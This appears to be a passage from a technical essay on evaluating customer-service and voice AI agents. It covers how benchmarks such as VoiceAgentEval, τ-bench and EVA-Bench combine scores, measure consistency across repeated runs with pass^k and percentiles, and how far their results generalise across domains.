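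Across all 12 models in VoiceAgentEval, the task-flow score (TFC) varies by 0.124 and the interaction score (GIC) by 0.133, so their influence on the combined score is close to the stated 55 to 45. However, the four lowest-ranked models account for most of the spread in GIC. Among the top eight, TFC varies by 0.080 and GIC by only 0.033. After weighting, TFC can separate two of these models by up to 0.044 and GIC by up to 0.015. A company using the combined score to choose among the better models is therefore mostly comparing their TFC, even though GIC carries 45% of the weight.

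One remedy is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, describes several ways to do this. The best known is the z-score, which subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Standardising the scores of all 12 models would not change their order. But standardising the top eight alone would move Claude 4 Sonnet from third to fifth, because dividing by the small spread in GIC gives differences in GIC more weight. A model's rank can then depend on which other models were tested. Raw scores avoid this problem, which is a good reason to leave them unstandardised and publish the spread.

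Researchers who worked with the MultiWOZ corpus of written dialogues were using a combined score years earlier:

Combined = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offered something that fits the user's request, such as a hotel in the right area. Success also requires the system to provide every detail the user asked for, such as the phone number. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is used as a measure of fluency and measures how much the system's wording overlaps with what a person wrote at the same point. *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (2019) used the combined score to select its best model and report results, and *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) still reported it.

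The combined score gives BLEU twice the weight of Inform or Success, but BLEU often matters less because systems differ less on it. *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares its own system with MANTOD+. The new system has a lower BLEU (17.10 against 19.20) but a higher combined score (105.00 against 97.55), because its average of Inform and Success is 9.55 points higher. Offering the wrong hotel lowers both Inform and Success, so this one error reduces the combined score twice.

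A combined score inherits the flaws of its components. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, object that BLEU compares each reply with a single human reply, although a dialogue usually allows many good ones. They also rescored 13 systems with the same program and found that the published scores were not comparable, partly because the teams had prepared the text in five different ways. The formula also can't be used for live conversations, because they have no human reply to compare with. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) tested its system with a simulated user and could therefore compute only Inform and Success. VoiceAgentEval's GIC uses scores from an LLM judge instead, so the total includes the judge's errors.

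### When one score makes up for the other

In a weighted average, a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on the other. Statisticians call this compensation. Take two imaginary agents:

| | TFC | GIC | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.683 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.7275 | 0.727 |

Agent A converses perfectly but does badly on the procedure, while Agent B is somewhat awkward but does much better on the procedure. Their weighted averages are almost the same because, under the formula, an extra 0.10 in GIC makes up for a loss of about 0.08 in TFC, however low TFC already is.

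That trade might be acceptable for a birthday greeting, but it is much harder to accept for an account security alert. Xu and colleagues describe their finance domain as having "zero-tolerance for errors" and their proactive care domain as putting warmth first, yet they give a single formula for the final score. The agent that always skips the bank's identity check gets a TFC of 0.77. With full interaction marks, its final score would be about 0.87, roughly level with Gemini 2.5 Flash's average.

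The last column of the table uses multiplication instead:

G = TFC^0.55 × GIC^0.45

This mean falls faster as either score gets low, and is zero if either score is zero. The two imaginary agents differ by 0.044 on this mean and by 0.0025 on the weighted average.

Using the geometric mean would not have changed the published ranking of the 12 models, though, because no model's two scores are far enough apart to alter the order. It also barely penalizes the agent that skipped the identity check, whose score would fall by less than 0.01 because its TFC of 0.77 is not especially low. The steps that agent completed already make up for the skipped one within TFC, before the two scores are combined.

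Another problem with the geometric mean is that it depends on the order of calculation. Combining the scores for each call and then averaging can give a different result from averaging first and then combining, whereas a weighted average is the same either way. For example, if an agent always has perfect interaction marks but gets a TFC of 1 in half its calls and 0 in the other half, the geometric mean of its average scores is 0.683, which obscures the fact that half the calls were useless. Computed call by call and then averaged, it is 0.5, because the useless calls count as zero.

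A geometric mean reduces how much a high score on one test can compensate for a low score on the other, but does not eliminate this compensation. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), who study how to build composite indexes, show that a family of such means has the same drawback as the ordinary average once the scores are transformed. For the geometric mean the transformation is the logarithm, so a percentage rise in one score still makes up for a percentage fall in the other.

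### Pass rules

A pass rule removes compensation between its conditions, because a dialogue has to meet every one of them. Dialpad's study of customer support used one for its verdicts. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, the fuller version of ServiceNow's EVA framework for voice agents, use two, and give the reason that simple averaging can hide a major failure on one measure. A conversation passes on accuracy only if:

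- the final database is exactly right;
- the agent scores at least 0.5 for faithfulness, meaning that what it said and did had a basis in its instructions, the policy, the tool results and the caller's own words;
- it scores at least 0.95 for speech fidelity, meaning that it spoke codes, dates and amounts correctly.

A conversation passes on experience only if the agent scores at least 0.8 for turn-taking, 0.5 for moving the conversation forward and 0.5 for conciseness. The researchers ran each of 12 systems five times on each of 213 scenarios.

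Two of these systems illustrate how much the rule affects the results. Each links a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech generator, and their average experience scores are nearly identical.

| System | Turn-taking | Conciseness | Progression | Average | Passed on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | 0.283 | 0.835 | 0.737 | 0.618 | 0.7% |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B + Voxtral | 0.561 | 0.685 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 27.3% |

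The first system is more concise and makes better progress, but callers wait more than five seconds on average when it has to use a tool. If the scores are averaged, its good wording offsets the long wait, but under the pass rule nearly every conversation fails. Callers would probably agree with the pass rule here.

The pass rate loses detail. The system that pairs Gemini 3 Flash with a separate speech generator scored 0.019 for turn-taking, and one built on Parakeet, Gemma and Kokoro scored much higher, at 0.308. Yet their pass rates on experience were almost the same, at 0% and 1.0% of conversations. Background noise lowered the turn-taking scores of the chained systems by 0.12 on average, but their pass rates barely changed because most were already near zero. A developer who watched only the pass rate would miss both the deterioration and any early improvement.

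The thresholds are also a choice, and the OECD handbook notes that people often criticise threshold methods for being arbitrary and for ignoring how far a score lies above or below the threshold. A conversation needs a turn-taking score of at least 0.80 to pass, for example, so one that scores 0.79 fails. Bogavelli and colleagues checked their choices by comparing the judges' pass or fail verdicts on four measures with those of human annotators, who knew in advance which ratings counted as a pass. The kappas were 0.66 to 0.86, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 between two people. They also tried other thresholds and concluded that the pass rates did not result from scores bunching just above or below the threshold.

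A compulsory identity check would remove the worst case of compensation in the bank call. The bank could also fail any call in which the agent made an unauthorized promise, and use the final score to compare the calls that pass. The list of compulsory conditions has to stay short, because if all eight steps and all eight interaction dimensions were compulsory, almost every call would fail and the score would no longer separate good agents from bad ones.

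### Where the weights come from

The simplest source of weights is expert judgment. A bank's managers could say how much stiffness they would accept to avoid one missed step, and the weights could be set from their answers. This is quick, and it leaves the decision to the people who have to work with the agent. But the answers are opinions rather than measurements, and two managers may disagree.

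Xu and colleagues say they based the 55 to 45 split, like the weights within TFC, on comparisons with experts' scores, but again they publish no results. They explain the 70 to 30 splits within TFC by saying that key steps and coverage best predicted real task success, but they give no separate reason for the 55 to 45 split.

The missing numbers matter because several sets of weights may agree with the experts about equally well. The two scores tend to rise and fall together across the 12 models, and where they do, a 50 to 50 split and a 70 to 30 split will rank the calls in much the same order. A chart of agreement with experts at each possible weight would show whether 0.55 was clearly the best choice or one of many that would have worked about as well.

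In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed taking the weights from the users instead. Their framework, *PARADISE*, was for spoken dialogue systems and defines performance as

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success. It is the same kappa that measures agreement between graders, but it compares the information the agent and the user exchanged with the correct information. Each cᵢ measures a drawback of the dialogue, such as its length or the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings. N turns each measure into a z-score, so that seconds and turns become comparable. Researchers ask users how satisfied they were, then use linear regression to find the weights α and wᵢ that best predict the users' answers from the measures.

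Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for two train-timetable agents, each with eight users. Agent A confirms every detail with a yes-or-no question. Agent B slips the confirmation into its next question. Agent A gets the task right more often (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs 27 repair turns per dialogue, while B needs about 10. The regression gives

Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

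Dialogue length drops out because it nearly duplicates the number of repairs. Agent B scores higher, at 0.44 against −0.44, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The weights are no longer based on anyone's opinion about what should matter, and readers can check them against the ratings.

Results were different with a real system, TOOT. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to it and found that satisfaction depended most on how well the system recognised speech, then on task success (a weight of 0.33), then on elapsed time (−0.14). Walker and colleagues had warned against applying weights to other agents or tasks without testing them. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when researchers fitted the weights on one system and tried them on others, the predictions were much better for TOOT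 than for ANNIE. The method also failed to distinguish between groups of users.

On outbound calls, what satisfies the customer can differ from what the business wants, or should want. Someone who owes money may be happiest with a collection agent who never asks for it, and a customer may be annoyed by an identity check even though it protects them. Weights based only on satisfaction would push agents to skip such steps. The ratings would also have to come from real customers, because simulated ones are too polite and too easily pleased. A bank could instead run the regression on another outcome, such as whether the customer complained again within a month, which is closer to what it wants from Zhang Qiang's call.

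PARADISE and VoiceAgentEval both assume that the parts of a score add up, and changing the weights doesn't remove that assumption. Walker and colleagues state it openly and allow that later data might call for interaction terms, which let the value of one part depend on another. Such terms seem likely to be needed in customer service, where a warm manner is worth a good deal if the agent also solves the problem but may only prolong the call if it doesn't.

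### One number or two

A company can deploy only one agent on a given line, so it has to weigh task flow against interaction. With a formula, the weights are visible and the same for every candidate, whereas a manager comparing the two scores may weigh them differently each time. A single number also makes it easier to track an agent across versions. The OECD defends its own composite indexes on similar grounds, saying that readers find them easier to interpret than a long list of separate indicators. It adds that readers often misinterpret them when they can't see how the index was made.

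Reporting the two scores separately is useful because different jobs need different agents. Xu and colleagues recommend models like Claude 4 Sonnet, with high TFC and lower GIC, for strict tasks such as verifying information or scheduling appointments, and more balanced models for customer service. These recommendations depend on the separate TFC and GIC scores and could not be drawn from the final score alone.

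Comparing the two scores can also rule out models without choosing weights. Doubao-1.5-32k beats eight of the other 11 models on both TFC and GIC, so no positive weights could put any of those eight first. The remaining four models, doubao-1.5-32k, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, form what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every count. Bogavelli and colleagues also report a Pareto frontier, which contains four of their 12 systems. None passes more than half its conversations on both accuracy and experience. The closest is GPT-Realtime-1.5, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience.

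Keeping the scores apart also helps explain why they diverge. In EVA-Bench, the most accurate chained systems tended to be slow and the faster ones were less accurate, which suggests that response time is something to fix. VoiceAgentEval's text results give less reason to expect a trade-off, although Xu and colleagues suggest one in their abstract. Models with higher TFC also tend to have higher GIC, and a higher score on one goes with a lower score on the other only among the four models on the frontier.

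Two separate averages don't show how many conversations did well on both measures. If GPT-Realtime-1.5 passes 47% of conversations on accuracy and 57% on experience, the share that passed on both could be anywhere from 4% to 47%. At the low end, almost every caller got either a correct result or a tolerable conversation, but not both. A model's average TFC and GIC scores have the same limitation. If VoiceAgentEval published both scores for each of its 150 calls, a bank could count the calls that were good on both and apply its own weights and compulsory steps.

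## Whether the agent succeeds every time

The agent, the simulated customer and the LLM judge can all behave differently between runs, so a benchmark that runs each test case once records only one of the agent's possible results.

Chance variation between runs has a limited effect on a benchmark's overall average. With 150 pass-or-fail calls and a true success rate of 75%, it gives the average a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. That could reorder two close competitors, but it wouldn't make a poor agent look good. The result of a single call is much less informative, since an agent that passes once might pass that same call nine times in ten or only three times in ten. A business needs to know which, because each customer gets one call and a good average doesn't help those whose calls fail.

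### All of the runs or any of them

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this with τ-bench. They call it pass^k, and it is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, a mean of 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs and 15 ways to choose four of the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

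Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32% instead. That shortcut gives too high a result on average, because 6 out of 8 is only an estimate of the agent's true success rate, and overestimates raise the fourth power by more than underestimates lower it. The counting formula is unbiased but very noisy for a single task. One more success would have raised pass^4 from 21% to 50%, so the measure needs many tasks to be useful.

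Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, a measure from code generation that asks for at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, pass@4 is 100% because only two runs failed, so any four runs must include a success. Even an agent that succeeds in only 2 of 8 runs has a pass@4 of 79%, though its pass^4 is 0. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit the bank, which can't call Zhang four times and keep only the best call.

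Pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If an agent always completes the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 60%. If it has a 60% chance of completing each task, its pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. These are the two extremes, because pass^k can't be higher than the mean success rate or lower than the mean raised to the power k.

Over thousands of calls, both of those agents would fail about 40% of customers. But a bank could find out which requests the consistent agent can't handle and give them to human staff, while the other agent might fail on any request.

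### τ-bench then and now

The best agent in the 2024 τ-bench paper, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, an average of 48.2% across the two domains. Its pass^8 in retail, the proportion of tasks completed in all of eight trials, was below 25%, less than half its single-trial rate. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The simulated customer's temperature was 1, so the wording of the same request varied between trials.

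Current models do far better on the successors to those tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects developers' own results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists the same model at 91.9%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% in the airline domain too.

Sierra's newest text domain, banking, is much harder. The agent has to search 698 internal documents for the rules, and each task draws on an average of 18.6 of them. Some procedures affect one another, so carrying out the right steps in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state. The best scores have risen quickly since March 2026. The latest, as of the start of December, come from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

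| Domain | Model | Average success | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | Between 97% and 99% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | Between 71% and 92% |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Banking, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Banking, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Between 7% and 51% |

Sierra measured pass^4 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The other rows give the lowest and highest pass^4 mathematically possible for each average, since their source pages report only one score per model. In telecom, these limits are so close together that measuring pass^4 would add almost no information. In banking, an average of 51.3% could come from an agent that completes about half of the tasks every time or from one that rarely repeats a success.

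### When the more accurate agent is the less consistent one

Rankings can change when an agent has to succeed every time. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 has the best average among the organisers' baseline models at 68%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 67%. When an agent has to succeed in all three runs of a task, Opus leads with 58%, and GPT-5.2 drops to third with 53%.

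In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models in two ways and tested them on τ-bench's retail tasks. One version learned from ordinary successful runs, and the other from successful runs in which a second model had checked each action before the agent took it. The first version had a slightly higher average success rate, 27.6% against 26.1%, but the second was more consistent, with a pass^4 of 16.5% against 12.2%.

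Their airline results show a larger reversal. Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on averaged 43.0%, compared with 32.5% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, but its pass^4 was lower, at 16.0% compared with 24.0%. The small model isn't necessarily the better choice, because pass^k is only as reliable as the test's verdicts, and this test can pass an agent that does nothing. The agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the original airline tasks, and it would pass the same ones in every run, so its pass^8 would also be 38%. A weak model that often leaves the database unchanged can look consistent for the same reason.

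### Best and worst runs of the same conversation

Laban and Hayashi measured consistency in their sharding experiment, which gave models the same instructions either in one message or in pieces. They had ten scores between 0 and 100 for each instruction and condition, and took two figures from them:

Aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. When tasks moved from single-turn to multi-turn, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. Most of the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, where the gap for one instruction is usually close to either 0 or 100. An average gap of 50 on such tasks means that a model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about half of the instructions.

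The more capable models were also more consistent in the single-turn conditions, but in multi-turn conversation all 15 models were about equally unreliable. A company that chose a model for its consistent single-turn results would therefore have gained little consistency in conversation.

Setting the temperature to zero cut the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction came in one message. In the multi-turn condition, a gap of about 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Models aren't perfectly deterministic at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can grow over the rest of the conversation.

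These percentiles would suit VoiceAgentEval better than pass^k. Its final score is a number between 0 and 1, so pass^k would first need a rule for which calls count as passes. With ten runs of each test case, Xu and colleagues could publish the 10th percentile next to the average without one. A bank could then see how low the score falls when a typical call goes badly. Having the judge score some transcripts several times would also show how much of the gap between the two figures comes from the judge and how much from the conversation.

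### Has reliability risen with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released in February, borrowed a broader idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The later version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran each model five times on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remain after the removal of faulty ones, and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. Their twelve metrics fall under four headings:

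- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes with disturbances. The team made one tool call in five fail, changed formats (such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM") and reworded the customer's request. Most recent models lost little on τ-bench.
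- Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it has failed. After each run it rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. On τ-bench the models were overconfident, and for most of them the ratings were no better than chance at picking out the failures.
- Safety is whether the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does, as judged by GPT-4o. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the newest models had far fewer violations overall.

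Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of the average so that high scores on the other three can't obscure a rare disaster.

Even the moderate gain on τ-bench may partly reflect higher accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that is always 100% confident therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The team's dashboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, shows this pattern in its March 2026 results. An agent with 83.1% accuracy scored 0.87 for predictability, and one with 50.0% accuracy scored 0.51.

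Consistency of results is a cleaner measure. The current formula for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. It gives 1 to an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 to one that succeeds four times in five. The dashboard seems to have used a simpler version in March, because all of its figures are whole 26ths, as they would be if they gave the share of the 26 tasks with the same result in every run. On that reading, it is possible to work out roughly how many tasks an agent completed all five times:

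| Agent's place on the dashboard | Accuracy | Tasks with the same result in all five runs | Tasks completed in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 83.1% | 20 of 26 | 17 to 20 |
| 2nd | 78.5% | 13 of 26 | 10 to 13 |
| 6th | 59.2% | 17 of 26 | 9 to 13 |

The agents in second and sixth place are 19 points apart in accuracy but may have succeeded every time on the same number of tasks. The top two are less than five points apart, yet the leader succeeded every time on at least four more tasks than the runner-up. These differences are rough because they come from only 26 tasks, but they are too large to ignore when choosing an agent.

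Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate attention, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. They accept this for perfect agents but point out that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Results from the τ-bench family support both points. In telecom, accuracy is high enough to leave little doubt about consistency. In banking, pass^4 more than doubled between March and May while the average rose by less than half, so reliability improved along with capability, but the best model still completed only about a fifth of the tasks in all four attempts.

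### How many runs are enough

Running a task five times can reveal that an agent is inconsistent, but five successes aren't enough to show that it is dependable. An agent that completes a task only 55% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate on one task is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

Nobody will run all 150 of VoiceAgentEval's test cases 300 times for every new version of an agent. But some failures do more harm than others, so a bank could run most of the cases a few times each and the identity check hundreds of times. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that the standard should depend on how much the agent does alone. An agent that gets nine in ten refunds right may save a lot of work if a person reviews each one before it goes out, but without that review the bank would get one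 refund in ten wrong.

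## Whether results hold across domains and sub-scenarios

Running a test case many times shows whether an agent can repeat a success on that case, but not how it would handle a different kind of call. Companies that consult a benchmark usually handle calls it doesn't include. Xu and colleagues made generalisation one of VoiceAgentEval's objectives and chose six domains to test it. But people use "generalisation" for at least three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

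### Three meanings of generalisation

- **Equal performance:** an agent does about equally well in every tested domain.
- **Stable ranking:** the agents come in the same order in every tested domain.
- **Transfer:** results carry over to domains that nobody has tested.

Three imaginary agents show how equal performance and a stable ranking can come apart:

| Agent | Delivery notices | Loan collection |
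|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Agent A leads B by 0.05 in both domains, although both do much worse at loan collection. Agent C does equally well in both, but it comes last in one and first in the other. Each score in the table is the sum of four parts:

score = average level + ability of the agent + ease of the domain + fit between this agent and this domain

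To test whether an agent performs equally well across domains, a benchmark has to publish a score for each domain and separate the domain's difficulty from the agent's ability in it. Agent A could have scored 0.80 because it is bad at collecting loans, or because the loan checklist is longer and stricter. Scores from people who handled the same calls would help settle this. The other agents' scores also help, since a domain in which every agent does badly is probably hard.

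Whether agents keep the same ranking across domains is easier to test, because all agents in a domain face the same level of difficulty, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The test only requires publishing every agent's score in every domain, with enough calls in each to distinguish a real change in ranking from chance.

Evidence that a result transfers to new domains depends on how many domains were tested. Suppose agent A leads agent B by 0.05 on average over six domains, and the true lead varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average lead then has a standard error of at least 0.03/√6 ≈ 0.012, and more calls in the same six domains would not lower that minimum. The calculation treats the six as a random draw from all the domains that matter, but designers choose domains deliberately, often because they have data for them.

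### Six domains and one score per model

Xu and colleagues describe a different demand for each of VoiceAgentEval's domains:

| Domain | Main demand on the agent |
|---|---|
| Customer service and support | Turn a hostile customer into a cooperative one while solving the problem |
| Sales and marketing | Overcome distrust of salespeople with evidence of the product's value |
| Human resources | Assess candidates who are also assessing the employer |
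| Finance and risk control | Make no errors and obey strict rules about sensitive data |
| Research and information collection | Stay neutral and show that the survey isn't a sales call |
| Proactive care and notification | Show warmth and allay suspicion of a hidden commercial motive |

They say that these demands require "fundamentally different capabilities". If so, a model that persuades well might do badly at staying neutral, and the ranking should change from domain to domain. But their paper reports only overall scores for each model, so readers can't test this or any of the three claims. The top model's 0.888 could come from similar scores in every domain, or from 0.95 in five domains and 0.58 in finance.

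Scores by domain would also test the paper's advice to use models like Claude 4 Sonnet for strict procedures. If that advice is right, Claude 4 Sonnet should rank higher in finance than in customer service, and Xu and colleagues could check this with the 150 calls they already have.

The scoring only partly reflects the sub-scenarios' different demands. Each sub-scenario has its own checklist of steps, but the eight interaction dimensions and their weights are the same everywhere, and none of them measures persuasion or neutrality. A survey agent that asks "Don't you find the app convenient?" would lose no interaction marks, even though the leading question makes the answer unreliable. It would lose task marks only if its checklist covered leading questions.

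The domains also overlap, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. Seven of the 30 sub-scenarios involve a bank, and they fall in four domains. One customer service call is really a sale of technical support, and a delivery notice in the proactive care domain includes an offer of a paid service. But because banks appear in several domains, comparing scores for the bank complaint, the loan collection and the bank's maintenance notice would show how a call's purpose affects the score when the type of company stays the same.

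### Where the scenarios come from

All 30 sub-scenarios are based on five real conversations. Xu and colleagues scored real dialogues for completeness, logical consistency and informativeness, took the top five, and wrote a persona from each by hand. A language model then adapted these personas to other kinds of business while keeping their structure and level of detail, partly so that the benchmark wouldn't reveal sensitive business information.

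The rewriting gives the benchmark a wide range of subjects, but it doesn't produce 30 independent samples of business calls. With five conversations and six domains, at least one domain probably isn't based on a real conversation from that domain. If a model turns a recruitment call into a loan collection call by changing the names, the goal and the objections, the result will lack the things that surprise debt collectors in real calls, unless the model has another source for them. Choosing the most complete and logical conversations also favours calls that went reasonably smoothly over those that broke down.

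Some of the resulting sub-scenarios are similar. In four of the five research calls, the customer's main objection is that the call may not be genuine, so an agent with a good answer to that objection has an advantage in all four. The experts who reviewed the checklists for each business area could have caught steps that made no sense there, but they were correcting existing scenarios.

Dialpad's benchmark started from far more material. Laskar and colleagues took the top ten industries by recurring revenue and, in each, the three organisations with the most calls. This gave them about 350,000 transcripts, which they reduced in stages:

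1. A language model listed the steps that the human employee took in each call, and a clustering program grouped similar sequences into 858 workflow clusters.
2. From up to ten transcripts per cluster, the model wrote a skill, which is a set of instructions for one kind of task. An LLM judge repaired errors and discarded weak skills, which left 130.
3. Domain experts checked these and kept 80.
4. The model invented customers and situations for the 80 skills, which produced 1,800 candidate scenarios.
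5. GPT-5.5 generated a conversation for each candidate and Claude 4.5 Opus rated the results. The team kept the top 500 scenarios in which GPT-5.5 had succeeded.

Each of the 80 skills is therefore based on its own group of real calls. The skills represent the real distribution of calls less well than one might expect from the 350,000 figure, because about nine in ten clusters were dropped. The judge checked for missing steps and contradictions, which are probably more common in descriptions of complicated work, so the remaining skills may be simpler than average.

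The filter in the last step keeps only scenarios that a strong model, GPT-5.5, can complete, which shows that they are possible and that their tools and instructions work. But it also removes scenarios that are possible but too hard for GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can't show where a better agent would do better. The remaining scenarios are still hard. The best of the 17 tested agents passed only 45.0% on average across the judges.

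The filter can also change the ranking. Suppose GPT-5.5, agent A and agent B each complete 500 of 1,000 candidate scenarios, so A and B tie at 50%. The filter keeps only the 500 that GPT-5.5 completed. If A has much the same strengths as GPT-5.5, these might include 400 of A's successes but only 250 of B's, and A would then score 80% to B's 50%. Five of the 17 tested agents besides GPT-5 itself are OpenAI models and may have gained in this way, though the results don't show how much. Running a few agents on a sample of the 1,300 rejected candidates, after people had removed the broken ones, would show whether the order changes.

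### How much 150 dialogues can tell

VoiceAgentEval has 150 test cases, but the five in each sub-scenario share a procedure, a checklist and a business setting. If the checklist for booking an appliance repair contains an unclear step, an agent may lose marks on it in all five cases. The fifth case then adds less information than a case from a new sub-scenario would.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n dialogues come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group, the dialogues carry as much information as

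n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 150 dialogues in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 150/3 = 50. The standard error of an average score is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n_eff. Xu and colleagues report neither the correlation nor the standard deviation, so the table below assumes a standard deviation of 0.15 and tries several correlations.

| Correlation within a sub-scenario | Equivalent independent dialogues | Standard error |
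|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.021 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.027 |

The top two models are 0.006 apart, half of the smallest standard error in the table.

Scores could also be correlated within each of the five original conversations. If each conversation led to six sub-scenarios, and scores from different sub-scenarios with the same origin had a correlation of only 0.1, the 150 dialogues would provide about as much information as 27 independent dialogues, instead of 50. The standard error would rise to 0.029.

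These larger errors apply to claims about outbound calls in general, which are the claims almost all readers care about. Someone who cares only about these 30 sub-scenarios can treat them as fixed, and then only the variation between customers and between repeated runs matters.

The formula also shows that, for the same number of calls, adding sub-scenarios reduces the standard error more than adding customers to each one. With a correlation of 0.5, doubling the customers in each sub-scenario from five to ten lowers the standard error only from 0.021 to 0.020, and an unlimited number of customers would still leave it at 0.019. Doubling the sub-scenarios from 30 to 60 requires the same number of calls and lowers the standard error to 0.015.

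Error bars for a single domain are much wider. Each domain has 25 dialogues in five sub-scenarios, equivalent to about eight independent dialogues under the same assumptions, so its average has a standard error of 0.052. A 95% interval would extend about 0.10 in each direction, roughly the gap between the first and last of the 12 models in the overall ranking. Even if Xu and colleagues published all the domain scores, readers could detect only large differences.

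### Comparing models on the same cases

All 12 models were tested on the same 150 cases, so comparisons between them are more precise than these error bars indicate. Suppose two agents score 0.95 and 0.93 on an easy sub-scenario, 0.80 and 0.78 on a harder one, and 0.65 and 0.64 on the hardest. Each agent's scores vary by about 0.3, but the difference between the agents is only 0.01 or 0.02. A paired comparison averages the differences between the agents on each case, which cancels out the difficulty they share.

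If both agents' scores have a standard deviation σ, and r is the correlation between their scores on the same cases, the standard error of their difference is

SE = σ · √(2(1 − r) / n_eff)

With σ = 0.15, n_eff = 50 and no correlation, the standard error of the difference is 0.030. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.013, which is still twice the gap between the top two models. That gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation were about 0.99, or about 0.97 if pairing removed all the clustering and made the 150 differences independent. Correlations that high are unlikely when the simulated customer and the agent both vary from run to run. A paired comparison could more plausibly confirm larger gaps, such as the 0.043 between the first model and the seventh, but it requires the scores of individual calls, not just the averages in the paper.

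### Different kinds of difficulty in TurnFlow

Chen and colleagues break down their results, which the VoiceAgentEval paper does not, but they do so by type of challenge rather than by domain. Their labels OAI-5.5 and ANTH-O-4.6 presumably refer to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Type of scenario | Average of nine models | Range | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking several constraints | 92.0% | 87.0–96.0% | OAI-5.5 |
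| Constraints that collide | 57.4% | 49.0–79.0% | ANTH-O-4.6 |
| A hard rule against a preference | 57.2% | 48.5–73.2% | OAI-5.5 |
| A plan that no longer makes sense | 25.0% | 10.5–54.4% | Kimi-K3 |
| A request that keeps growing | 24.6% | 10.1–44.3% | Kimi-K3 |

No model performs equally well across the types. If a benchmark had tested only constraint tracking, every model would have appeared good at multi-turn conversation, with little difference between them.

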